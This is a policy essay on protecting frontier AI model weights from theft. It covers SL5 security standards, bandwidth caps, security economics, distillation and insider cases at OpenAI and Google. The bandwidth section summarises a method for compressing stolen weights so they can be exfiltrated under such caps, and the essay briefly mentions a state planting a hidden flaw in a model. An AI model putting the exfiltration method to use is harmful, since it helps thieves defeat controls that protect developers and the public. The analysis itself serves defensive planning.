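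Nobody has settled whether these measures are enough over long distances. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether several good encryptors in series can secure a long-distance link against a leading state. They rule out direct network connections between enclaves and require any transfer above an enclave's bandwidth limit to travel on encrypted disks. That could make it impossible to train one model across distant data centres with present methods. Their one suggestion, which they call speculative, is to train at each site separately and exchange updates by courier once a day.

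### The staff

The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. At every level, applicants fill in a background form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. For the top two levels, the company also interviews the applicant and people who know them. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and there must always be two of them. Everyone else, including a technician from the chip supplier, needs an escort the whole time. Keeping two people in a zone around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or at least nine full-time employees, before allowing for holidays, sickness or time spent escorting visitors. A developer with ten such zones would need to recruit, vet and monitor about 90 people.

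Planning and building the facility takes a different kind of expert. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) tried to work out what would protect an AI data centre from a state. They started from the losses to be prevented and worked back to requirements, and found that they needed specialists in each subject to get the details right.

A company can train a guard or an administrator, but it can't see much of what a government knows about foreign spies. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that private vetting can be good enough for SL5, and suggest that companies may need government help, including through classified contracts. They also have no settled way to screen foreign employees to an equivalent standard, or to monitor staff closely in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

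### What a bandwidth limit costs

The hardware cap on data leaving an enclave is easier to understand than most of these controls, and it shows how a safeguard can be a burden every day after it is installed. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) puts the principle, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no attacker can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes of anything. (The cap does nothing about someone who walks out with a disk.)

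The SL5 draft sets no figure for the cap. Sending a terabyte would take about 93 days at one megabit per second, the rate used earlier as an illustration. But a thief could compress the weights first, and *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines how small an attacker could make them. Developers who compress a model need the result to run efficiently, whereas a thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later.

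Brown and colleagues' method divides the weights into small groups and replaces each group with the closest match from a short list of patterns. It then does the same to the remaining errors, up to four times. After the theft, the attacker rebuilds the weights and trains the model briefly to restore its abilities. In the main experiment, they compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, and its accuracy on a broad multiple-choice test fell by only 1.6 percent. This retraining used about 0.01 percent as much data as the model's original training. When the same retraining was applied to random weights, the resulting model did no better than guessing, so the knowledge came from the compressed weights.

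The paper describes this as sixteenfold compression, though it is closer to fourteenfold when measured from the usual 16 bits per weight. It estimates 100-fold compression in extreme cases.

| Limit on the link | 1 TB uncompressed | Compressed 16 times | Compressed 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 14 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 5.8 days | 22 hours |
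| 62.5 kilobits per second | 4.1 years | 93 days | 15 days |

Compression matters most if the developer is relying on catching the thief during the transfer. Suppose the developer has a 2 percent chance each day of noticing it. The thief then has a 15 percent chance (0.98⁹³) of sending the uncompressed file unnoticed over 93 days, but an 89 percent chance of sending the compressed file over 5.8 days. To make the compressed transfer take 93 days, the developer would have to cut the cap by a factor of 16.

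I would not read too much into the exact factor.

The model in the main experiment was tiny by frontier standards. Larger models seem to compress better, since a 70-billion-weight model kept its numbers almost intact at 0.1 bits per weight, but Brown and colleagues inferred from the numbers alone that such a copy might still be useful. Developers also often serve models that they have already compressed by a factor of two or four. If the terabyte file is one of these, a thief can compress it less, and a further fourfold reduction gives 23 days instead of six.

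How much a bandwidth cap restricts customers depends on what they ask for. Brown and colleagues assume that an average text user receives about 5,000 words a day, or roughly 30 kilobytes. A one-megabit link can carry that for about 360,000 people if they spread their use evenly over the day. If each person also receives a one-megabyte picture, the link can serve only about 10,000. A service with 360 million text users would need a gigabit link, which can carry a terabyte in just over two hours. A cap tight enough to stop theft therefore suits a small service much better than a mass-market one.

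Text usually compresses better than weights do, so developers can tighten the cap somewhat without customers noticing. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also describes a layered design in which the most capable model only answers short questions from a weaker model outside, which writes the full reply. The SL5 draft avoids the problem by allowing no public service on the protected network. Customers could then use only models that the developer considers safe to guard less closely.

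The bandwidth limit would also affect researchers. Studying a model's internal workings can produce enormous amounts of data, which would have to stay in the enclave along with the tools for analysing it. Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending out only summaries, or removing a model's lengthy reasoning and sending only the answer. Both save bandwidth, but a researcher who found something odd in a summary couldn't simply download the details, and any new analysis program would have to be tested and signed before it could run inside the enclave.

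### Does time bind at SL5?

A developer that starts today could not have a shielded building full of suitable accelerators by next spring, however much money it spent. The Institute for Security and Technology expects that, on the present path, SL5 will probably arrive after AI systems can automate AI research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that security against the most capable states could take many years, but this warning comes from RAND's 2024 study, so it isn't a separate estimate.

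RAND's more recent work on secure data centres complicates the claim, concluding that developers can build SL5 facilities for running finished models today, with proven technologies. Such a facility couldn't open soon, because RAND also calls for detailed design and prototyping to begin. But the finding suggests that a company may not have to wait for some inventions if it can accept restrictions such as little physical access. RAND recommends these facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A developer that wants to train new models and change its software every week still faces the unsolved problems with accelerators and long-distance links.

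The usual reply to the argument from lead times is that starting late is a decision. RAND warned in 2024 that adequate security might require companies to start investing immediately, and to invest much more than they were on course to. Suppose preparation takes three years and activation another six months. A developer that started in mid-2024 would be ready at the end of 2027, while one that starts in October 2026 would be ready in April 2030, after the Task Force's target. In 2028 the second developer would still be waiting for a building because of when it chose to start.

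Some evidence supports this reply. If time were the only obstacle, developers that wanted SL5 would already be ordering the items with long lead times, and the data centres now under construction would include at least the shielding. IAPS's warning suggests that most of them lack it. It is encouraging that security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI have helped with the draft standard, but advice costs a company far less than a building (the next section covers the price).

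The reply is less convincing for the earliest deadlines. Anthropic's earliest plausible date for automated research is early 2027. On the same three-and-a-half-year assumption, a developer that needed SL5 by then would have had to start in mid-2023, before RAND had defined SL5. A developer in 2024 also had no finished specification to order from. The Task Force's draft dates from March 2026, and NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft from July, so far only identifies threats and gaps and makes basic recommendations.

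Starting early might not solve some problems either. The SL5 draft requires developers to screen all incoming data for hidden attacks on their models, but acknowledges that the best available methods fail against sophisticated attackers. More money and an earlier start would have made a breakthrough more likely, but not certain.

A developer's responsibility for the delay therefore varies by item. It can commission a shielded building and start vetting staff whenever it likes, even if it has to guess at some details. It can press a chip maker for better accelerators, but the chip maker decides what goes into the design. Whether long-distance links can be made safe is a research question that no single company controls. A developer that has ordered nothing probably has too little time to meet any SL5 deadline before about 2029. Whether it can meet a later deadline depends mostly on whether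 it starts now.

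## What security costs and why a rich company may still spend too little

A developer may protect its weights poorly because it can't afford better security, or because it can afford it but expects too little in return. Extra money helps only in the first case. Telling which case applies requires knowing how much protection costs and how much of the damage from a theft would fall on the company itself.

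### The price of the highest level

In an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, Sella Nevo proposes that government and industry jointly build full-scale SL5 facilities, which he says would require "tens of billions in funding". The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would run them, as they do the Department of Energy's national laboratories. He wants small pilot facilities built first, which could run finished models but not train new ones from scratch.

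Nevo doesn't itemise the sum, and much of it may be the ordinary cost of a data centre rather than the cost of security. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that an ordinary one-gigawatt AI data centre owned by one of the largest American cloud companies costs about $8.5 billion a year. The total rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Epoch's inputs include servers, cables, land, water and payroll taxes, but no separate item for security.

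Epoch converts the purchase price of servers and networking into a yearly cost by counting 24 percent of it each year, which covers both wear and the cost of capital. If this equipment accounts for three-quarters of the $8.5 billion yearly cost, it would cost about $27 billion to buy, not including the building. An ordinary facility of this size therefore already costs tens of billions of dollars, so Nevo's figure is compatible with a security premium as low as 5 percent or as high as 50 percent.

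The table gives a rough idea of the premium for one such site. The staffing numbers come from the earlier example of ten Red Zones with two people always present. The salaries and the two $1 billion purchases are invented.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff for ten Red Zones | 90 people at $300,000 each | $27 million |
| Shielding and other construction | $1 billion, at Epoch's 13 percent a year for buildings | $130 million |
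| More secure servers and encryptors | $1 billion, at 24 percent a year | $240 million |
| Slower processing | 10 to 20 percent less output | $850 million to $1.7 billion |

The first three items add about 5 percent to the cost of the site. The fourth, the loss from slower computing, is larger than the other three together. This figure is based on Jain and colleagues' estimate of the delay that confidential computing adds, and on the assumption that the site's output falls by the same proportion, though good engineering might prevent that. If output falls by even half that much, a developer still loses more from slower computing than it pays for walls and guards.

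The largest technology companies could pay for a facility like this. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after first-quarter earnings, as reported by Tom's Hardware. A $30 billion facility would take about 4 percent of that. If security made up a fifth of the facility's price, it would add $6 billion, or less than 1 percent of the four companies' planned spending. Protecting everything they build to the same standard would, at the same rate, take $145 billion. Confining the most valuable weights to one site is therefore much cheaper than securing every site where a company might want to use them.

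Lower security levels need less construction, but much of their cost doesn't shrink with the size of the company. As a guess, suppose that meeting RAND's 262 controls for SL3 takes 200 specialists for a year, at $500,000 each including their equipment, or $100 million in total. That is 1% of the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion a year, but a third of the budget of one that spends $300 million. The smaller company would probably have fewer sites and employees to cover, so its actual cost would be lower, though not 30 times lower.

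### The price of slower work

Security also takes up researchers' time and machine time, and this lost time may never appear in a security budget. RAND describes SL5 inference facilities whose software is fixed, so a team that wants to try a new way of running a model has to do it elsewhere. If security rules slow research by a tenth at a developer that spends $5 billion a year on it, the developer loses the equivalent of $500 million a year. Thiergart and colleagues therefore argue that standards for AI data centres should be "productivity-optimised" as well as secure.

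Idle machines are expensive too. An analysis of gaps in data-centre standards by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an intruder and recovering afterwards. On Epoch's figures, a one-gigawatt site costs about $23 million a day. Shutting it down saves little of that, because Epoch's inputs imply that electricity is only about 7 percent of the total.

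Suppose the security team sees signs of a break-in and wants to stop the whole site for three days, at a cost of about $70 million. If stopping would prevent a theft that costs the company $20 billion, it's worth doing whenever the chance that the alarm is genuine exceeds 0.35 percent, so even quite weak evidence is enough. But if the company stops for a weak alarm every week, the site will be idle three days in every seven, which gives the company good reason to ignore such alarms or pay for better detection. FAI warns that monitoring methods that work in ordinary corporate networks may not handle the volume of traffic in an AI data centre.

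A delayed release can cost even more. If a new model would bring in $500 million a month and security work delays it by three months, the company loses or postpones $1.5 billion in sales, 15 times the $100 million assumed for SL3. An executive who objects to the cost of security may really be objecting to the delay.

Most of these indirect costs begin only when a developer moves its work into the secure facility, so Nevo wants the government to develop the tools for SL5 now without requiring anyone to deploy them yet.

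### How much a company would choose to spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a company should spend to protect a given set of information. Their model, now standard in the economics of security, uses four quantities:

- *v*, the probability that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing more
- *L*, the potential loss
- *z*, the extra spending on security
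- *S(z, v)*, the probability that an attack succeeds after that spending

The company chooses *z* to make its expected net benefit as large as possible:

net benefit = (v − S(z, v))L − z

The first part is the reduction in expected loss, and the second is what the company pays for it. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before, and that no amount removes the risk entirely. The company should keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. It should never spend as much as vL, the entire expected loss, because it would save less than it spent.

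Gordon and Loeb then examined two families of breach function:

S₁ = v / (αz + 1)^β and S₂ = v^(αz + 1)

Here α and β measure how much protection a dollar buys. In both families, for any α above zero and β of at least one, the company's best level of spending is less than vL/e, where e is about 2.718. That is about 37 percent of its expected loss, and the best level is often far lower. In the first family with β equal to one, for example, it never exceeds 25 percent.

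If a hypothetical developer has a 20 percent chance of losing its weights to an attack, and its private loss would be $20 billion, its expected loss is $4 billion. The model therefore caps its extra security spending at about $1.5 billion.

Gordon and Loeb define the loss *L* as the damage from a breach multiplied by the probability of an attempt. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) restates the expected loss as the product of vulnerability, attack probability and damage. If a theft would do $20 billion in damage and the chance of an attempt is only one in two, the expected loss falls to $2 billion and the cap to about $740 million.

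The formula for the best level of security spending doesn't include the company's wealth. A developer with $100 billion in the bank and one with $5 billion should spend the same amount if they face the same risks, losses and choice of safeguards. Once the richer company has spent that amount, another dollar of security saves it less than a dollar, so it will sensibly spend any extra money on something else, such as more processors.

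### Harm that falls on other people

An externality is a harm that an activity imposes on people who have no say in it. If a criminal group steals a model and uses it to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients bear most of the damage. The developer loses some sales and some of its reputation, and may lose a lawsuit. Nevo gives an example of sabotage in which a foreign government plants a hidden flaw in a model to exploit in a future war. The company's profits don't suffer as long as there is peace.

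An intelligence service that steals a model and uses it quietly doesn't compete with the developer for customers, and the developer may never discover the theft. A competitor that sold access to the stolen model would do much more damage to the developer's business, but possibly less to everyone else. A company that follows its own interest may therefore have the least reason to guard against the intelligence services that SL5 is meant to stop.

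In 2015, Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues extended the model to cover externalities, the losses a breach causes to others. They found that these losses raise the socially best level of spending by at most 37 percent of their expected value. Suppose a theft from the invented developer would cost society $200 billion, including the company's own $20 billion. The external loss is $180 billion, and at a 20 percent chance of theft its expected value is $36 billion. The cap on socially best spending therefore rises by about $13.2 billion, from $1.5 billion to nearly $15 billion.

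These are ceilings, so the gap between what the company would spend and what society would want it to spend could be smaller. The first breach function gives actual amounts. With β equal to one and α set so that the first $1 billion halves the chance of a breach, the results are:

| Extra spending | Chance of a breach | Company's expected loss plus spending | Society's expected loss plus spending |
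|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | $4.0 billion | $40.0 billion |
| $1 billion | 10% | $3.0 billion | $21.0 billion |
| $2 billion | 6.7% | $3.3 billion | $15.3 billion |
| $5.3 billion | 3.2% | $6.0 billion | $11.6 billion |
| $15 billion | 1.25% | $15.3 billion | $17.5 billion |

Spending $1 billion on security is best for the company, but society would be best off if it spent $5.3 billion. At $1 billion, society is about $9.4 billion worse off than it would be at $5.3 billion. Spending $15 billion, roughly the social cap, would be too much even for society, because the last few billion would buy very little protection.

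The answer depends heavily on the social loss, which nobody knows. Someone who thinks a stolen model would mostly save a rival some money will put it close to the private loss, in which case companies already have about the right incentive, but someone who thinks the thief might build weapons with the model will put it many times higher. Gordon and Loeb say they did not intend their model for national assets or catastrophic losses. It assumes a risk-neutral company, which treats a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion. Most people would pay extra to avoid the gamble, so the model probably gives too low a figure for security spending when losses are this large.

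### How firm the 37 percent limit is

Gordon and Loeb proved their limit for two families of functions and left open whether it held for all others that met their conditions. It doesn't. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructed a counterexample in 2006 from this function:

S = v(1 − z/b)^k while z is less than b, and zero after that

In it, *b* is the amount of money that buys complete protection. As *k* falls towards 2, the most a company should ever spend rises towards 50 percent of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb had ruled out complete protection, but Willemson showed that changing the far end of the curve satisfies their conditions without affecting the result. Without a further technical requirement on how smoothly the curve bends, *k* can fall towards 1, and the maximum share can rise towards 100 percent.

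When *k* is close to 1, each dollar buys nearly as much protection as the one before, so a company that has reason to start spending has reason to continue until the risk is almost gone. The invented developer's cap would then rise from $1.5 billion to nearly $4 billion, and society's from $15 billion to nearly $40 billion. Willemson adds that there is no reason to think any of these functions describes a real defence. The 37 percent figure is therefore a result about certain curves, so a developer can't use it to show that it already spends enough.

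The assumption that each dollar buys less protection than the one before may not hold for security against theft. A thief needs only one open route, so closing half of them may achieve little, and the last few safeguards may be worth more than the first. A company that stops halfway because its early spending brought little improvement could be making a mistake even by its own standards.

Attackers also react to what a defender does, which a fixed *v* leaves out. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models both sides and finds that a rational defender may want to invest as much as the whole potential loss, which in the invented case would be $20 billion instead of $1.5 billion. The best policy can also jump from spending everything to spending nothing as the system's initial vulnerability changes. Gordon and Loeb's formula gives too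 low a figure for a broad range of vulnerabilities.

In Gordon and Loeb's second family of breach-probability functions, extremely vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that a company does best to spend nothing on it. In one example with a potential loss of $400,000, spending is worthwhile only when the chance of a successful attack is between about 10 and 70 percent. A developer that thinks a leading intelligence service would almost certainly succeed might reason the same way and spend its money on stopping criminals instead. Anthropic's published security claim covers most attackers but not the state programmes that target it specifically. This is consistent with such reasoning, but it doesn't prove that anyone at Anthropic made the calculation.

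One company may be unable to reduce a 95 percent risk by much, but that is a poor reason for a country to leave weights exposed. Several companies and a government could share the cost of new security methods that none of them would develop alone.

### Whether distillation makes theft less valuable

The value of the weights, treated as fixed so far, depends on what else a thief could do. One alternative to stealing them is distillation, which needs only the model's answers.

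In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI described this practice in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They allege that six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) have extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies consider distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and say it greatly shortens development and lowers its cost. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

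The companies reach the models through resellers and pools of shared premium accounts, and automatically switch to another route when one is blocked. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost only $250,000, and bulk subscriptions could lower that. Stealing the weights might take a long operation by skilled people and could end in prison sentences or sanctions.

The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, so the original version can't have learned from GPT-5. The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the true cost of distilled data. At the assumed price, the tokens would have added little to that figure. Most of the omitted cost is the research and computing that American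 companies had paid for. These problems don't undermine the general claim that Chinese companies distil American models on a large scale, but they are a reason not to infer exact savings from the agencies' account.

Distillation lowers the private value of protecting weights. Rivals have less reason to attempt a theft, and a successful theft does less damage because the developer is already losing its advantage. In Gordon and Loeb's model these effects multiply. If distillation halves both the chance of an attempt and the damage from a successful one, the hypothetical private loss falls from $20 billion to $5 billion, and the cap on spending falls from $1.5 billion to about $370 million.

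Openly released models have a similar effect. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a month more than it would if anyone could run an equally good model for free. A theft on the day of release could cost it at most $12 billion if open models take a year to catch up, or $3 billion if they take three months. With a 20 percent chance of a successful theft, the shorter lead lowers the cap on spending from about $880 million to $220 million. If the lead lasts only three months, the model would also lose its value before some of the slower safeguards could be ready.

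The argument has limits, because a distilled model is only a partial copy. Its maker still has to train a model and keep access to the original, and the original's developer can interfere. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists some of the agencies' suggestions: providing less detailed reasoning, varying how the model reaches a correct answer, or quietly sending suspected accounts to a weaker model. None of these works against someone who has the weights. A thief could also use the weights to generate unlimited training data, including the model's full reasoning, without being monitored.

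If developers follow this advice and distillation gets harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. Open models might also fall further behind, since some of the companies accused of distillation release their models openly. A developer that cuts its weight security because rivals can distil its models would regret that decision once it stopped them from doing so.

Distillation also requires querying the model, which outsiders can't do if its developer keeps it to itself. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft SL5 standard mainly for a developer that uses its best models for its own research. To copy such a model, a rival would have to steal the weights or learn how the developer trained it. (RAND considers training know-how much harder to contain than the weights, so even perfect protection of the weights would not preserve a developer's entire lead.) Distillation and open models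 therefore weaken the case for guarding an ordinary commercial model much more than the case for guarding an unreleased one.

Open models reduce a company's loss from theft more than they reduce the harm to other people. An open model three months behind the frontier may be nearly as useful to a business as the frontier model. But if the newest model is the first that can find a certain kind of software flaw, three months of exclusive use could be worth a great deal to an attacker, and defenders would need that time to fix the flaws.

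### Where money binds

A well-funded developer can afford SL3. The assumed cost of $100 million is well below the $1.5 billion that the hypothetical company could justify spending in its own interest. Even if a theft would cost it only $2 billion, it could still justify spending about $150 million. Such a company might resist the effect on its researchers and release dates, which a bigger security budget does not remove.

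Companies' promises also suggest that affordability isn't the main limit, because the richest developers don't necessarily promise the most security. Nevo points out that Google DeepMind plans only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Google's parent, Alphabet, is one of the four companies behind the $725 billion, so a shortage of money can't explain the modest promise. Google may still protect its weights better than its framework requires.

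Suppose a small developer has an annual budget of $300 million and would lose $500 million if someone stole its weights. With the same 20 percent risk, its own interest justifies at most about $37 million of extra security. It can't easily afford $100 million for SL3, and spending that much wouldn't be in its interest anyway. A theft may still do great harm to others if the developer's model is nearly as capable as those of bigger companies. A grant would help only if the developer had to spend it on security. It might do better to rent space from a provider that already has the safeguards, so that many customers share the fixed cost.

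At SL5 the answer depends on how much of Nevo's figure is for security. If a facility costs $20 billion and the company would build it solely for security, it's a bad investment for a developer with an expected loss of $4 billion, even if it makes theft impossible. Society, with an expected loss of $40 billion, gains if the facility more than halves the risk. If the company needs a data centre anyway and security adds only $2 billion, the company also gains if the risk falls by more than half, provided the restrictions on its work cost it nothing. But they probably will cost it something. If they reduce output by 10 to 20 percent, as assumed earlier, a one-gigawatt site would lose another $850 million or more every year, and the company's gain would disappear within about two years.

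The largest companies therefore have the money for an SL5 facility but may not have enough reason to spend it. A government could change that by paying part of the cost, making developers liable for more of the harm from stolen weights, or requiring the protection. It could also lower the price for everyone by funding research on tamper-resistant hardware, as Nevo proposes. None of these measures would deliver a shielded building or a redesigned processor by next year, so lack of time is a bigger obstacle to meeting the earliest deadlines than lack of money.

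## Decisions inside companies: speed, access and rivalry

A developer that can afford better security still has to decide whose work to slow down. It can make many of these decisions alone. Reducing the number of employees who can copy its weights, for example, doesn't require a new building, a better chip or a law. If leadership is holding security back, the signs should be clearest in measures like this one, which cost little and could take effect within months.

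### From proposal to decision

Suppose 1,000 employees at a developer can copy the weights but only 50 need to, and a security engineer proposes removing the other 950 people's access. If each person with access has a one-in-2,000 chance each year of stealing the weights, for money or under threat, the proposal would cut the annual chance of an insider theft from about 39 percent to about 2.5 percent.

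The engineer takes the idea to the head of security, who needs the head of research to agree. Researchers without access would need to use a restricted interface or wait for approval, so some experiments would take longer. The head of product may object too, because the programmers who would build the interface are busy with a launch. If the three can't agree, the chief executive decides. Larger changes involve more people. Anthropic expects many of its safety and security goals to need coordination between departments and across reporting lines.

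The head of research has an advantage in this argument because researchers can name an experiment that finished late, while the head of security can only point to a theft that might have happened.

It also matters who the head of security reports to. If it's the head of research, a security proposal may never reach the chief executive. A security chief who reports directly to the chief executive will be heard, but by someone who also wants the launch to happen on time. Only the board can overrule a chief executive, and directors learn most of what they know about a company from its executives. A security chief who can speak to the board in private can inform directors without going through the chief executive. This would matter even more at SL5, because under the SL5 Task Force's draft the company's own security chief certifies the facility.

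OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in 2024. Its members included Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency who had also joined OpenAI's board, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report republished by The Star. A director with that background can ask management better questions about foreign spies, but someone still has to tell the board when a proposal has been rejected at a lower level.

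### What researchers would have to give up

RAND's July 2026 report on algorithmic insights, meaning the methods and know-how behind AI models, describes how strict security would change researchers' daily work. RAND lists 44 ways to steal these insights and defines five security levels for protecting them. Each level adds measures to the matching level for weights. The main principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing research into parts and letting people see only the parts they need.

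| Insight level | Examples of measures | What changes for a researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Teams share sensitive work only with those who need it | Some internal discussions are closed |
| 3 | Formal compartments with access lists and codewords; no personal devices or removable drives | A colleague may not be allowed to explain a result |
| 4 | Two people present for the most sensitive material; remote work only from approved places; strict rules on foreign travel | Working late alone, or from a conference, becomes difficult |
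| 5 | No remote work on protected research; nobody belongs to two top compartments; living quarters on site | The job may dictate where a person lives |

Dividing researchers into compartments limits what a spy can learn, but also what colleagues can learn from one another. If 600 researchers can all talk freely, there are 179,700 possible pairs. Splitting them into six sealed compartments of 100 leaves 29,700 pairs, about 83 percent fewer. A spy in one compartment then learns about one project instead of six, but a researcher may never find out that someone in another compartment has already solved the problem they are working on.

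Researchers would also lose some of their tools, because at level 4 RAND rules out AI coding assistants that run outside the developer's own systems. This could be a serious loss in a company where AI writes most of the code, as it does at Anthropic. A frontier developer could run its own model inside the protected network, but its staff couldn't use a competitor's assistant even if it was better.

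RAND expects security levels 1 and 2 to impose little burden. Staff would notice the constraints at level 3, though defence contractors already work under similar ones. Levels 4 and 5 would fundamentally change how a company is run. At level 5, the rules allow no exceptions, even when systems are down.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about security measures that would hurt productivity. Most people on both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether it was worth the expense for a particular organisation. Only one of the 20 workshop participants had expertise in AI research, so people who would run the security measures outnumbered the researchers who would have to work under them.

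These restrictions are a poor guide to what weight security requires, because nobody can pass on weights in a conversation. RAND gives the example of a company that aims for security level 4 for its weights but only level 2 for its insights. A chief executive who refuses to seal off research teams can therefore still restrict who can copy the weights.

### OpenAI's breach and the memo to its board

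In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed it. The hacker didn't get into the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, and the breach became public only in July 2024.

According to The Star, the executives kept quiet because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, and because they took the thief for a private person and knew of no link to another state. But a private individual could still sell what the hacker did take to a government or a competitor. The episode is evidence of how the executives handled disclosure, but only weak evidence of how well they protected weights. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, said in 2024 that the company had started investing in security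 years before ChatGPT.

Leaders elsewhere were also unsure how much harm a theft would do. In June 2024, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said it probably wouldn't be hugely harmful to society if someone else had the company's latest technology. An executive who believes this has little reason, beyond protecting the business, to slow research to prevent a theft.

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the safety of future AI systems at OpenAI. In an interview reported in Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he said he had written a memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing weights or key algorithmic secrets. He said he shared it with some colleagues and a couple of people in leadership, most of whom found it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he also sent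 it to a couple of board members. By his account, the board then pressed management about security, management was very unhappy, and he received a formal warning.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. He says the company told him that the memo was a major reason, and that without it he would have received only another warning. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had dismissed him for allegedly leaking information to journalists. Aschenbrenner says he shared a document about safety planning with outside researchers after removing anything sensitive, which he calls normal practice at the time.

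These accounts conflict, and the published evidence doesn't show which is right. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, employees who heard Aschenbrenner's may have become less willing to take a security problem to the board. If his account is correct, the memo led the board to press for better security but also contributed to his firing.

In the same period, a group of current and former OpenAI employees called for stronger protection for whistleblowers, and many said they feared retaliation. thezvi's *OpenAI #8* also describes a dispute over OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, which stop people who leave the company from criticising it. These complaints were about much more than weight security, so they are only indirect evidence that executives suppressed warnings about it.

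RAND includes whistleblower reporting and protection among its measures for insight level 2. It also wants developers to stop staff from sending sensitive insights over insecure channels and, at level 4, to review what they publish. A company that enforces these rules will have more grounds to dismiss people who share documents with outsiders. It therefore needs a safe internal route for complaints, or it may also silence people trying to report bad security.

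### An insider at Google

The Google engineer in Thiergart's example, Linwei Ding, took trade secrets, not weights. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. During this time he was discussing a senior job at one Chinese technology company and founding another.

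Ding's methods were simple. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, he copied documents into a notes app and turned the notes into PDF files. A Google security manager testified that this removed the information identifying Google as the author and so evaded the company's internal security systems, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that he also had an intern use his badge so that he would seem to be at the office.

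Ding's lawyers argued that Google hadn't taken reasonable steps to keep the material secret. They said that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue, that some of the documents had no confidentiality notice, and that nobody seemed to understand the labelling system. The defence had an incentive to make Google look careless, and the jury still found that Ding had stolen trade secrets. But if the access figure is right, Google had let far more people read the documents than could have needed them, a problem that didn't come from a shortage of money or secure buildings.

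The case shows that a rich company with a strong reputation for security can leave valuable secrets open to a single employee for almost a year. It doesn't show how many people at Google could copy a model, because design documents are harder to restrict than weights. Many engineers have to read them to do their jobs.

The courts may not deter the next insider much. In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains. The remaining counts carried up to ten years each, but on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than 12 months.

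### When companies choose a weaker safeguard

A former security practitioner, commenting online about SL5, recalled that organisations would ask for a certain level of assurance, hear that only one measure would provide it, and refuse that measure. They usually then adopted something far weaker and treated it as equivalent. The practitioner predicted that nobody would adopt RAND's requirements for isolated networks and secure supply chains, and doubted that even these could protect a file in constant use from a leading state's top-priority operation for two years.

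This is one person's recollection, without names or numbers, but it suggests what to look for. A company might promise an isolated network and then allow a growing list of exceptions, or enforce an output cap in software when the requirement was for hardware. The practitioner saw an early sign of such exceptions in RAND's own 2024 wording, which strictly limits, rather than bans, external connections to a network that is supposed to be completely isolated.

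In May 2025, Anthropic excluded the best-placed insiders from its security claim instead of adding protection against them. This fits only part of the pattern, because the company published the change and so didn't present the weaker protection as equivalent.

### What leaders did quickly in 2026

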